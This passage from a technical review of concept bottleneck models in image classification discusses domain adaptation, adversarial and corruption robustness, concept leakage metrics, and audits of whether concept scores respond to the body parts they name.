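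Different parts of the method helped with different shifts. On corrupted images and Camelyon17, most of the gain came from aligning the concept scores, and alignment alone did better than all three parts combined. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, alignment hardly helped, but retraining only the label predictor did about as well as the full method or better. When the experimenters used only alignment on Waterbirds and let the concept vectors move freely, worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero.

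These results fit the two-part structure of a CBM. Blur distorts the concept scores, so the encoder needs fixing, whereas a reversed background changes how the scores relate to the label.

CONDA's largest gain was on Waterbirds, where it raised the post-hoc CBM from 32.0% to 60.7%. That is no better than zero-shot CLIP, which supplied some of the stand-in labels. After adaptation, land-related concepts counted in favor of "waterbird", so the model had partly replaced the old background shortcut with its opposite. The new concept vectors are more encouraging, since the naming program matched three of the five to feathers, wings and a beak.

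CONDA trains a CBM to match the predictions of models that have no concepts. This helps when those models are more accurate than the CBM, but it can lower the CBM's accuracy when they are less accurate. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the CBM with unnamed concepts was more accurate than both of those models, and CONDA lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 85.1%. The experiment used fairly mild corruption, level two out of five, because CLIP was too inaccurate at level five to provide usable labels.

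Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, later ran CONDA on other data with very poor results. On a 200-species version of Waterbirds, where zero-shot CLIP scored 1.9%, CONDA lowered a post-hoc CBM's score from 29.0% to 0.8%. Poor teacher models could explain that drop. A fall from 72.1% to 13.1% on skin images is harder to explain that way, because the zero-shot model scored 69.8% there, so CONDA's settings may have been wrong for that dataset.

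*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) argues that existing ways of improving CBMs on unfamiliar medical images are hard to deploy quickly in a new clinic because they need either extra training or a model like CLIP at test time.

### Training with unlabeled images from the new domain

Developers sometimes have unlabeled images from the new domain before training. Xu and colleagues' method, CUDA, uses them together with labeled images from the old domain. It computes concept vectors like those of a CEM and trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict from these vectors which domain an image came from. CUDA also trains the concept encoder to make this prediction difficult, so that the vectors become similar across the two domains.

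Perfect similarity would be a mistake if the domains really differ. If 19% of the birds in one domain are brown and 17% in the other, forcing the concept scores to match makes some of them wrong. CUDA therefore caps the encoder's reward for confusing the discriminator:

L̃_d = min(L_d, τ)

Here L_d is the discriminator's error and τ is a threshold. Raising the error above τ does not improve the encoder's objective, so small differences between the domains can remain.

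Xu and colleagues justify the design with a bound on the error in the new domain:

new-domain error ≤ old-domain error with true concepts + ½ · discrepancy + η + R · concept error

The discrepancy measures how far apart the concept vectors of the two domains are, η is the smallest combined error that a single label predictor can achieve on both, and R is a constant. The concept error in this bound is measured in the *old* domain, so a model could satisfy the bound while predicting the wrong concepts for the new images, as long as it predicted the labels correctly.

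CUDA was tested on birds, digits and skin conditions, with three transfers of each kind. On average, it beat the best of five adaptation methods without concepts by 81.2% to 68.3% on birds, 91.3% to 77.3% on digits, and 78.7% to 77.1% on skin conditions.

The average for birds combines tasks with opposite results. On the usual two-class Waterbirds task, CUDA scored 92.9%, while the methods without concepts scored between 43.5% and 56.0%. Even an ordinary CBM with no adaptation scored 74.8%. But when the task was to name one of 200 species, the best method without concepts, GH++, beat CUDA by 4.0 points in one test and 4.8 in the other.

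A likely reason is that the concept labels supply information about the bird that the two-class label lacks. A network trained on species labels already has to learn the bird's details, so concept labels add much less. None of the five competing methods used concept labels, so these results can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the layer. Xu and colleagues report that adding concept learning to an existing adaptation method performed poorly, which suggests that labels alone are not enough.

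The skin experiments tested transfer from one range of skin tones to another, using 48 concepts that dermatologists selected. CUDA's lead over the best method without concepts was at most 2.5 points. Within each transfer, the unadapted CBM had the same accuracy in every run, to two decimal places, so it may have been predicting the most common diagnosis for every image.

### Corrupted and adversarial images

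Results on blurred or noisy images are less favorable to concept layers than results on images with misleading backgrounds. In Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's tests, ordinary CBMs did no better than a standard network on corrupted bird images. The post-hoc and label-free CBMs discussed above did slightly worse than a linear probe on corrupted CIFAR images.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its model, HypCBM, has more stable concepts than a label-free CBM when images are corrupted. The paper measures stability with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts active in both the clean and the corrupted image divided by the number active in either. HypCBM's similarity stayed above 0.7 even at the worst of five corruption levels, about 0.35 higher than the label-free CBM's. But stable concepts may be consistently wrong, and the test didn't include a model without concepts.

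An adversarial image is one that an attacker has deliberately degraded, with changes too small for a person to notice, to cause a particular error. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that searches for the image change that most alters the predicted concepts without altering the predicted label or changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. The attack can remove concepts, add them or do both. On a knee x-ray, for example, it can make the model report a large bone spur while the arthritis grade stays the same, which might lead a doctor to treat a problem that doesn't exist.

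Jointly trained CBMs were more vulnerable to this attack than sequentially trained ones. Sinha and colleagues defend against it by training the concept encoder alone for the first half of training and the whole model afterwards, and by including adversarial images in the training data. A standard network has no concepts to attack, so their experiments don't show whether a concept layer makes label predictions more or less robust.

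Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, compared the models' labels under attack and found that CBMs were more robust than standard convolutional networks, especially when the CBMs were trained sequentially. This is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding, because an attack can change the concepts without changing the label.

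Zhang and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results by attacking an image generator. A post-hoc CBM kept its accuracy better than a standard classifier with the same backbone when the attack changed the random vector from which the generator makes a bird image, but it did worse when the attack changed the generator's concept values. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also considers attacks through concepts a particular weakness of these models.

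Zhang and colleagues also measured guaranteed robustness with a technique called randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to the generator's vector many times and takes the most common prediction. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is 0.13. On birds, the *standard* classifier generally had both the higher accuracy under noise and the larger R, so the CBM's advantage under attack didn't extend to the guarantees.

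The number of concepts had little consistent effect on stability. On a dataset of ten everyday classes, the CBM was slightly more stable than the standard model with 27 concepts and slightly less stable with 36. All these results come from generated pictures that both models initially classified the same way, and may not hold for photographs.

### Results by type of shift

The table shows the concept model's lead in percentage points on shifted data. Negative numbers mean the model without concepts was more accurate. For CUDA, the baseline on each transfer is the best of the five competing adaptation methods, none of which used concept labels.

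| Shift | Concept model | Baseline without a concept layer | Lead of the concept model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-rays, groups reversed (Yang and colleagues) | KnoBo | Linear probe | +28.1 |
| X-rays, groups reversed | KnoBo | LSL, with the same concept labels | +3.7 |
| Skin lesions, groups reversed | KnoBo | Linear probe | +19.8 |
| Skin lesions, groups reversed | KnoBo | LSL, with the same concept labels | +12.8 |
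| New hospital, Camelyon17 (CONDA experiments) | Post-hoc; label-free | Linear probe | −4.0; −1.9 |
| Waterbirds, backgrounds reversed | Post-hoc; label-free | Linear probe | −22.1; −7.9 |
| MetaShift, new background | Post-hoc; label-free | Linear probe | +4.1; +3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Post-hoc; label-free | Linear probe | −1.5; −2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | Post-hoc; label-free | Linear probe | −3.8; −3.1 |
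| Birds, corrupted (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou) | Joint CBM | Standard network | +0.1 |
| Waterbirds, two classes (Xu and colleagues) | CUDA | Best adaptation method | +36.9 |
| Waterbirds, 200 species, two transfers | CUDA | Best adaptation method | −4.0; −4.8 |
| Digits, three transfers | CUDA | Best adaptation method | +29.3; +2.3; +1.0 |
| Skin tones, three transfers | CUDA | Best adaptation method | +2.5; +0.2; +1.5 |
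| Adversarial images (Rasheed and colleagues) | CBMs | Standard network | Ahead |
| Attack on the generator's random vector (Zhang and colleagues) | Post-hoc | Standard network | Ahead |
| Attack on the generator's concepts | Post-hoc | Standard network | Behind |

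## What is concept leakage, and how is it measured?

Concept leakage is information in a concept's representation, about the label or other concepts, that the concept's true value does not contain. It can occur because a concept score is a number and can encode more than a yes or no. A model with a concept layer may therefore not base its label on the concepts, even without a bypass, although all these comparisons assume that it does.

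Suppose species A and species B are equally common and both have red wings. The true value of "red wing" is "present" for both, so it can't help to tell them apart. But suppose the encoder gives "red wing" a score of 0.71 on pictures of A and 0.64 on pictures of B. Both scores round to "present", and a person reading them would see two birds that probably have red wings. The label predictor can use the difference by computing

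log-odds of A = 100 · (score − 0.675)

which gives A a probability of 97% when the score is 0.71 and 3% when it is 0.64. The model now gets both species right, and nobody looking at the concept layer would see how.

Joint training rewards the encoder for using concept scores to distinguish species. If the encoder gave both species a perfect score of 1, the concept loss would be zero, but the label predictor would have to guess between them, at a label loss of 0.69. With scores of 0.71 and 0.64, the concept loss averages 0.39 and the label loss drops to 0.03, so the total loss is lower even when the concept-loss weight λ is 1. When λ is 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the concept loss adds only about 0.004 to the total. Scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would work just as well with a larger weight in the label predictor, and the concept loss would be only 0.02. Raising λ can therefore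 bring the scores closer together without stopping them from encoding the species.

A small distribution shift can break such a code. If a new camera lowers every "red wing" score by 0.05, birds of species A score 0.66. That still rounds to "present", but the model now gives A a probability of only 18%. Human corrections can also make predictions worse. If a person confirms that a bird of species B has red wings and sets its score to 1, the model gives A a probability close to 100%.

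### Accurate labels from irrelevant concepts

Leakage can occur without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, where the task was to tell odd from even and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a model using their true values could only guess. They trained the encoder on the concepts alone and then froze it. A label predictor trained on the encoder's scores reached 69% accuracy.

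Their explanation is that a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's decision boundary, and this distance depends on what the image looks like. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit images vary, and that direction alone distinguished odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. The encoder in this experiment was never shown a 4 or a 5, so there was little to determine where its boundary went. Its scores were informative simply because training hadn't made them identical.

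In a second experiment, the concepts had no meaning. Each one recorded which side of a random plane an image fell on, with the image's pixel values as its coordinates. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
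| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network working directly from the pixels scored 99%. Which side of a plane an image falls on is a fact about the image, and enough such facts narrow down the digit, so the accuracy in the middle column isn't due to leakage. Leakage is the gap between the columns, which grew from 3 points with one concept to 14 with a hundred.

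Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and trained a CBM jointly to predict whether at least two were positive, giving it concept labels for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign, which happens half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on the third, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a model using only the true values of the first two can't exceed 75% accuracy. The CBM scored above 90% whenever λ was 0.1 or less. When the concept layer had an extra unit for the third quantity, that unit didn't reliably learn it, and the two labeled concepts still carried information about it.

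The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In a toy problem, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The concept scores predicted it with 95.9% accuracy when they could take any value and 89.5% when the network restricted them to between 0 and 1. High accuracy from a concept layer is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

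### Measuring leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) divide leakage into two kinds and define a score for each. Both scores use mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about y.

*Concept-task leakage* (CTL) means that a predicted concept ĉᵢ tells more about the label than the true concept cᵢ does:

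CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the red-wing example, the label has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the true concept removes none of it, while knowing the score removes all of it, so CTL is 1, the maximum.

*Interconcept leakage* (ICL) means that two predicted concepts tell more about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

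If wing color and crown color are independent in a dataset of birds, but the "red wing" score is slightly higher on birds with yellow crowns, ICL is positive for that pair. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and over its pairs of concepts.

A third measure, from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, considers all the concepts at once:

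I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Concept leakage is the information that the predicted concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses.

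The measures can disagree. Suppose the "red wing" score also encodes whether the crown is yellow, and "yellow crown" is itself one of the concepts. CTL can count this as leakage, but the conditional measure doesn't, because the true concepts already include the crown. Now suppose that two scores each run slightly high or low at random, but always in the same direction for species A and in opposite directions for species B. Neither score alone carries information about the species or about the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero. The conditional measure detects the full bit of information that the two scores together carry about the species. A deeper network could use this information to predict the species, but a linear label predictor couldn't.

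Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on synthetic data in which they controlled how much extra information the concept scores contained. The estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, but they depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which uses decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, even though true leakage can't be negative. The measure also fell as expected when they raised λ in a jointly trained CBM, though again only on synthetic data.

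Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores, CTL and ICL, by replacing every predicted concept with its true value. A model that relies on leaked information should then do badly, because the true values don't contain it. The researchers compared each model's accuracy after this correction with that of a reference label predictor trained on the true concepts. On one synthetic dataset, two CBMs both had concept and label accuracies of about 99%, but after full correction one matched the reference and the other, which used logits, fell 30 points short. CTL and ICL differed between the two models even though their original accuracies were about the same.

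Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on CUB and lowest on skin lesions, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. CTL did better than an older measure, the oracle impurity score, in all eight settings, and ICL did better than the impurity score in five. The impurity score trains extra networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' representations.

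### What makes a model leak

A low λ was the most obvious cause of leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments. Leakage fell as they raised λ, but it leveled off above zero, and when λ exceeded about 10 the models often failed to learn the task properly.

Models that pass logits to the label predictor leaked more than models that pass probabilities. This may be because the label predictor can separate similar predictions with much smaller weights when it receives logits. In the red-wing example, it needs a weight of 350 to separate probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 as sharply as before, but a weight of only about 6 to separate the corresponding logits, 4.6 and 3.5.

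Missing concepts made leakage worse in 14 of 15 comparisons, in line with Mahinpei and colleagues' three-quantity experiment. Using a linear label predictor when the true rule was nonlinear also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder computed the nonlinear part of the rule and stored the result in the concept scores. This complicates CBM design because people choose linear label predictors to make the model easier to interpret.

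### Random words as concepts

Simple algebra explains why a linear post-hoc or label-free CBM with enough concepts can match a classifier on its backbone, whatever the concepts are. Let z be the backbone's feature vector, with d dimensions, and let each row of a matrix C be a concept vector, so that the concept scores are s = Cz. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w works well on the backbone. If there are d concepts and none of their vectors is a combination of the others, C has an inverse, and a label predictor with weights v = (Cᵀ)⁻¹w gives

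v · s = w · z

The concept model then makes the same predictions as the classifier without concepts. With two dimensions, for example, the concepts could be "jurisprudence", with the score z₁ + z₂, and "fifth", with the score z₁ − z₂. If cats have a positive z₁ and dogs a negative one, the label predictor can tell them apart by adding the two scores, which gives 2z₁. "Jurisprudence" is absent from every picture of a cat or a dog, so any information about the label in its score is leakage.

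Wang and Paschke (2026) state the general result in Proposition 4.1 of *Concept Flow Models*. If the classes are linearly separable in the d-dimensional feature space, they remain separable with high probability after projection onto a number of random concept vectors proportional to d.

Fewer can be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider features that lie in a subspace with only m dimensions. If the columns of U span that subspace and P contains at least m random concept vectors, then the original features a can be computed from the scores Pa:

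a = U(PU)⁺Pa

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The label predictor can rebuild the backbone's features and classify them as if the concept layer weren't there. Real features only roughly fit this assumption, but it helps to explain why small sets of random words work so well in practice.

Wang and Paschke tested this with a 512-dimensional CLIP model. A CBM whose concepts were 64 random dictionary phrases reached about 90% accuracy on the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10. They then compared random phrases with chosen concepts on five datasets, using the same number of concepts for each. The post-hoc CBM took its concepts from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, and LaBo used a language model to propose them. The last column shows results for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features.

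| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | Post-hoc CBM | LaBo | No concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 91.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 69.0% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | not tested | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | not tested | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 71.1% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

Choosing sensible concepts added less than 3 points on three of the five datasets. It added 13 on CUB, so the choice of concepts matters for telling similar birds apart, at least when there are fewer concepts than dimensions. The gap should shrink as concepts are added, and Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free CBM for ImageNet had nearly nine times as many concepts as this CLIP model has dimensions.

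Even the 13 points on CUB don't show that the model detects the concepts it names. Phrases about birds probably correspond to directions in which pictures of birds differ, which makes them more useful for classifying birds than random phrases. The vector for "yellow crown" could therefore help classify birds without responding to yellow crowns.

Tapli and colleagues found that linear CBMs did well when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. They propose judging a concept set before training by checking whether each image matches a few concepts strongly or many weakly. This check may catch a useless concept set, but it can't detect leakage because it doesn't involve the trained model.

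### What a low leakage score can miss

Measuring leakage exactly requires knowing the true concepts and how they determine the label, which is rarely possible with photographs. The robot benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues provides both. Its 7,680 robots differ in nine body parts, and a known rule decides whether each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The rule includes a little randomness, but a model given every feature could still predict the label correctly 99% of the time.

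Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four designs. They trained the models on concepts that an annotator might list after seeing only six of the ten foot shapes. The scores come from a single training run.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based CBM, which learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, appears almost free of leakage. But until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing pushes its concept scores to carry extra information about the label. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms in its loss, its accuracy rose by about 8 points. A leakage score describes the concept scores, so it is informative about a model's reasoning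 only if the model uses those scores.

The opposite error is also possible, because a score can contain information that the label predictor ignores. Skirzyński and colleagues checked for this with a second test. They intervened on each model with its own concept predictions, replacing a soft score such as 0.71 with the model's value for "present". This doesn't change whether any concept is predicted to be present, so a model that relies only on the concept values should perform just as well.

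With the same six-foot-shape concepts, the ordinary CBM lost nothing in this test despite its positive CTL, so its label predictor evidently didn't need whatever extra information the scores contained. The energy-based CBM lost 6 points on the robots where the researchers intervened, and the CEM lost 18. When a language model wrote the concepts and CLIP supplied the scores, the CBM lost 7.8 points whether its soft scores were replaced with its own answers or with the true ones. Most of the harm in that case came from replacing the soft scores, regardless of the new values.

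In this test, replacing a middling score with an extreme one also gives the label predictor an input unlike those it saw in training, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

Low leakage scores mean even less on the standard version of CUB. An encoder that looks up the species' concept list outputs the true values, so its CTL and ICL scores are zero even if it ignores the wings. The conditional measure by Makonnen and colleagues should also be close to zero for every model on CUB. Parisini and colleagues found that the true CUB concepts identify the species perfectly, so there is no uncertainty about the label for leaked information to reduce.

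CTL can also miss leakage when a detector makes mistakes. Misreading many wings removes information about the label, which can offset the information that leakage adds. Because CTL measures only the net change, it can be zero even when the detector leaks.

Neither CTL nor ICL works for the vectors in a CEM. Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so subtracting the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a long vector gives a meaningless result. Parisini and colleagues instead compared CEMs with one another. Models whose vectors carried more information about the label had higher label accuracy, while concept accuracy made no clear difference. Raising λ removed leaked information from the CEMs' concept probabilities, but their vectors came to hold more information about other concepts, so measuring only the probabilities would have wrongly suggested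 that leakage was falling.

More leaked information doesn't necessarily help on new data, either. In the robot benchmark, the CEM's concepts can't describe the four foot shapes missing from training, but its vectors record whether those feet are pointed or flat. A simple classifier trained on vectors from robots with the new feet distinguished the two with at least 99% accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained the same classifier on the familiar feet and tested it on the new ones, its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four training runs. The CEM's own label predictor, also trained only on familiar feet, was 7 to 20 points less accurate on robots with new feet than on robots with familiar ones.

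## Does a concept score respond to the thing it names?

Leakage measures compare concept scores with labels, so they can't show which part of a picture a score came from. A score of 0.97 for "curved beak" may depend on the beak, or the network may have recognized the species from its plumage and inferred the beak's shape from that. On an ordinary CUB photograph, both processes give the same score. The score is grounded only if it depends on the visible evidence for its concept, here the beak.

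In their audit of CUB models, Saralajew and colleagues treat poor grounding as a separate problem from a bypass. In a model with a bypass, concept scores can be correct without explaining the label. Scores are ungrounded when they come from something other than the properties they name, even if they fully determine the label. A strict bottleneck prevents a bypass, but its scores can still be ungrounded.

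### What CUB's labels can support

Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's species-level labels, which nearly all CBMs train on, agree with the original crowdworkers' marks for individual photographs on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the marks that workers were certain about raises agreement to 84% but discards 45% of the pairs. Even the 82% agreement is weaker than it sounds, because about four fifths of the species-level values are "absent", and a list that marked every concept absent would match them nearly as often.

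Some of the disagreements occur because a branch or the bird's pose hides the part in question, and others because birds of the same species differ, for instance between males and females, or because the worker made a mistake. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw a property that the species-level label marks as absent.

CBMs usually match the species-level labels on 95% to 97% of pairs. According to the audit, a model can get far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the picture shows it. This is a little too strong, because a model that detects a black wing the worker overlooked will match the species-level label but not the worker's. But a model can't detect a leg hidden behind a branch, and the species-level label is still "black leg", so some of the agreement above 82% must come from recognizing the species.

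The audit also asked how well the concepts identify the species. Classifiers that received the workers' marks for each photograph, with no image, reached at most 37.5% species accuracy. CBMs and CEMs commonly report more than 70%. (The species-level lists are no use for this test, because each list belongs to only one species.)

Saralajew and colleagues say that the 37.5% is a reference point, not a ceiling. Suppose workers mark a plainly black wing as black only 80% of the time. An encoder trained on their marks will learn to give every such wing a score of about 0.8, which is more reliable than any single worker's mark. An encoder can therefore legitimately exceed 37.5%, though it is hard to say by how much.

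### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The audit looked for a bypass by freezing each trained model and fitting a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the concept scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, its label predictor probably uses information that the scores don't contain.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on yes-or-no values | Probe on concept vectors |
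| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | no vectors |
| CEM | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | no vectors |

The CEM is more accurate than its concept scores alone can support, by 7.2 points with species-level labels and 15.3 points with labels for each photograph. A probe on its concept vectors recovers nearly all of the difference, so the vectors contain the information missing from the scores.

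The ordinary CBM also shows gaps, of 3.6 and 1.0 points. These can't come from a bypass, because its label predictor receives only the scores. They probably arise because that predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe used frozen scores. As much as half of the CEM's 7.2-point gap could have the same cause, but hardly any of the 15.3-point gap.

Most of the accuracy doesn't need a bypass at all. The CBM's concept scores alone identify 69% of the birds, almost twice as many as the workers' marks do. To find out how the species gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each score could depend on. They used BagNets, image networks in which every feature depends on one small square of pixels. At each location (u, v), the model computes a separate feature vector zᵢ(u, v) for each concept i and compares it with a learned vector pᵢ for that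 concept. The score is the best match anywhere in the picture:

sᵢ(x) = max over (u, v) of cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ)

They trained these models only on species-level concept labels, then fitted probes. The comparison model has the same design but uses ResNet50, an ordinary network whose features can depend on most or all of the 224-by-224-pixel picture.

| Visible patch | Share of the picture | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
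| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet50) | up to 100% | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The audit concludes that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside any local patch. This is plausible, but small patches also make real concepts harder to detect. A wing pattern may not fit into 33 pixels, and with 9 pixels the concept accuracy is lower than always answering "absent" would give. Some of the fall from 72% to 16% therefore comes from worse concept detection rather than from removing a shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues add that a BagNet may differ from ResNet50 in more than patch size and that they did not test every combination of settings. They offer the experiment as evidence about mechanisms, not an exact breakdown of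 where the accuracy comes from.

A cleaner comparison keeps the backbone fixed. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised the accuracy of species predictions based on its concept scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The label loss had pushed species information into the scores and made them less accurate for the concepts.

The length of the feature vector can also carry species information. An ordinary CBM's score for concept i is a dot product,

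sᵢ(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖g(x)‖ · cos θᵢ

where g(x) is here the image's feature vector, wᵢ the concept's weight vector and θᵢ the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but in one CBM the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% and hardly changed concept accuracy. That CBM was a weak one to begin with, and scores confined to a narrow range may simply be harder to learn from, so the collapse is not all evidence of hidden species information.

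### Which part of the bird?

Each score in the BagNet models comes from a single patch, so it can be traced to the pixels that produced it. CUB marks where 15 body parts are in each picture. For the concepts that the 33-pixel model correctly predicted as present, the audit checked whether the patch that produced the score was within about 34 pixels of the corresponding body part.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels per photograph |
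| --- | --- | --- |
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model was right about the wing but relied on another part of the image, usually the head, about four times out of five. The head is the best clue to the species, so a patch of head also predicts the wings, belly and tail.

Labels for each photograph weaken this shortcut but don't remove it. In a stricter test, the audit took pairs of concepts with the same descriptor, such as a white belly and a white throat, and measured how often the patch for one was closer to its own body part than to the other. The rate was 51.9% with species-level labels and 56.9% with labels for each photograph, compared with 50% for guessing.

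The model that reached 43% accuracy in the previous experiment is the same one that predicts wing concepts from heads. Its accuracy is close to the 37.5% that the workers' marks support, but this doesn't show that its concept scores respond to the parts they name.

### Removing the evidence

A CEM's scores don't come from single patches, so the audit tested the model by blurring the part named by each concept that was present. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by 0.034 on average, compared with about 0.031 for blurring an unrelated part and 0.017 for blurring a random area. Blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though the concept scores barely changed on average.

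When a probability is near 1, a large change in the network's evidence changes it only slightly. A fall from 0.999 to 0.965 is only 0.034, but it halves the log-odds, from 6.9 to 3.3. This could explain why the score changed so little, but not why it changed almost as much when the audit blurred the wrong part. Training on species-level labels also favors a score that doesn't change with the blur, because those labels stay the same when a part is hidden.

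The 33-pixel model responded more strongly. Blurring the named part lowered its scores by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring a random area lowered them by about 0.08. But this model showed the same reliance on the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

Earlier work found much the same using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, in both jointly and independently trained CBMs. They suspected that saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept models, but tests that remove part of the picture don't rely on these maps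 and also suggest that concept scores don't reliably depend on the parts they are named for.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* blacked out either the part a concept names or an unrelated part and measured how much the concept's predicted probability changed on average.

| Data | Model | Named part masked | Unrelated part masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
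| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Drawn triangles and squares | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Drawn triangles and squares | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

A CBM can learn to use the right part of a picture, as it did with the drawn shapes. The shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another, so the network had no shortcut to learn. On CUB, the CBM did not usefully distinguish the named part from any other. Its results on COCO, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, were between these two. Correlated concepts therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, although the CEM did badly even on the independent shapes.

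The same paper also searched for the most damaging changes to pixels *outside* the relevant shape. These changes could move the concept predictions of every CBM tested by at least 0.4, and those of the deepest ones by more than 0.9. Such worst-case changes would rarely occur by accident, so the masking results are a better guide to ordinary use.

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) deleted the region each concept names from CUB pictures and found that a label-free CBM's concept scores kept 87% of their value on average. The scores of their own model, which they trained to locate its concepts, still kept 79%.

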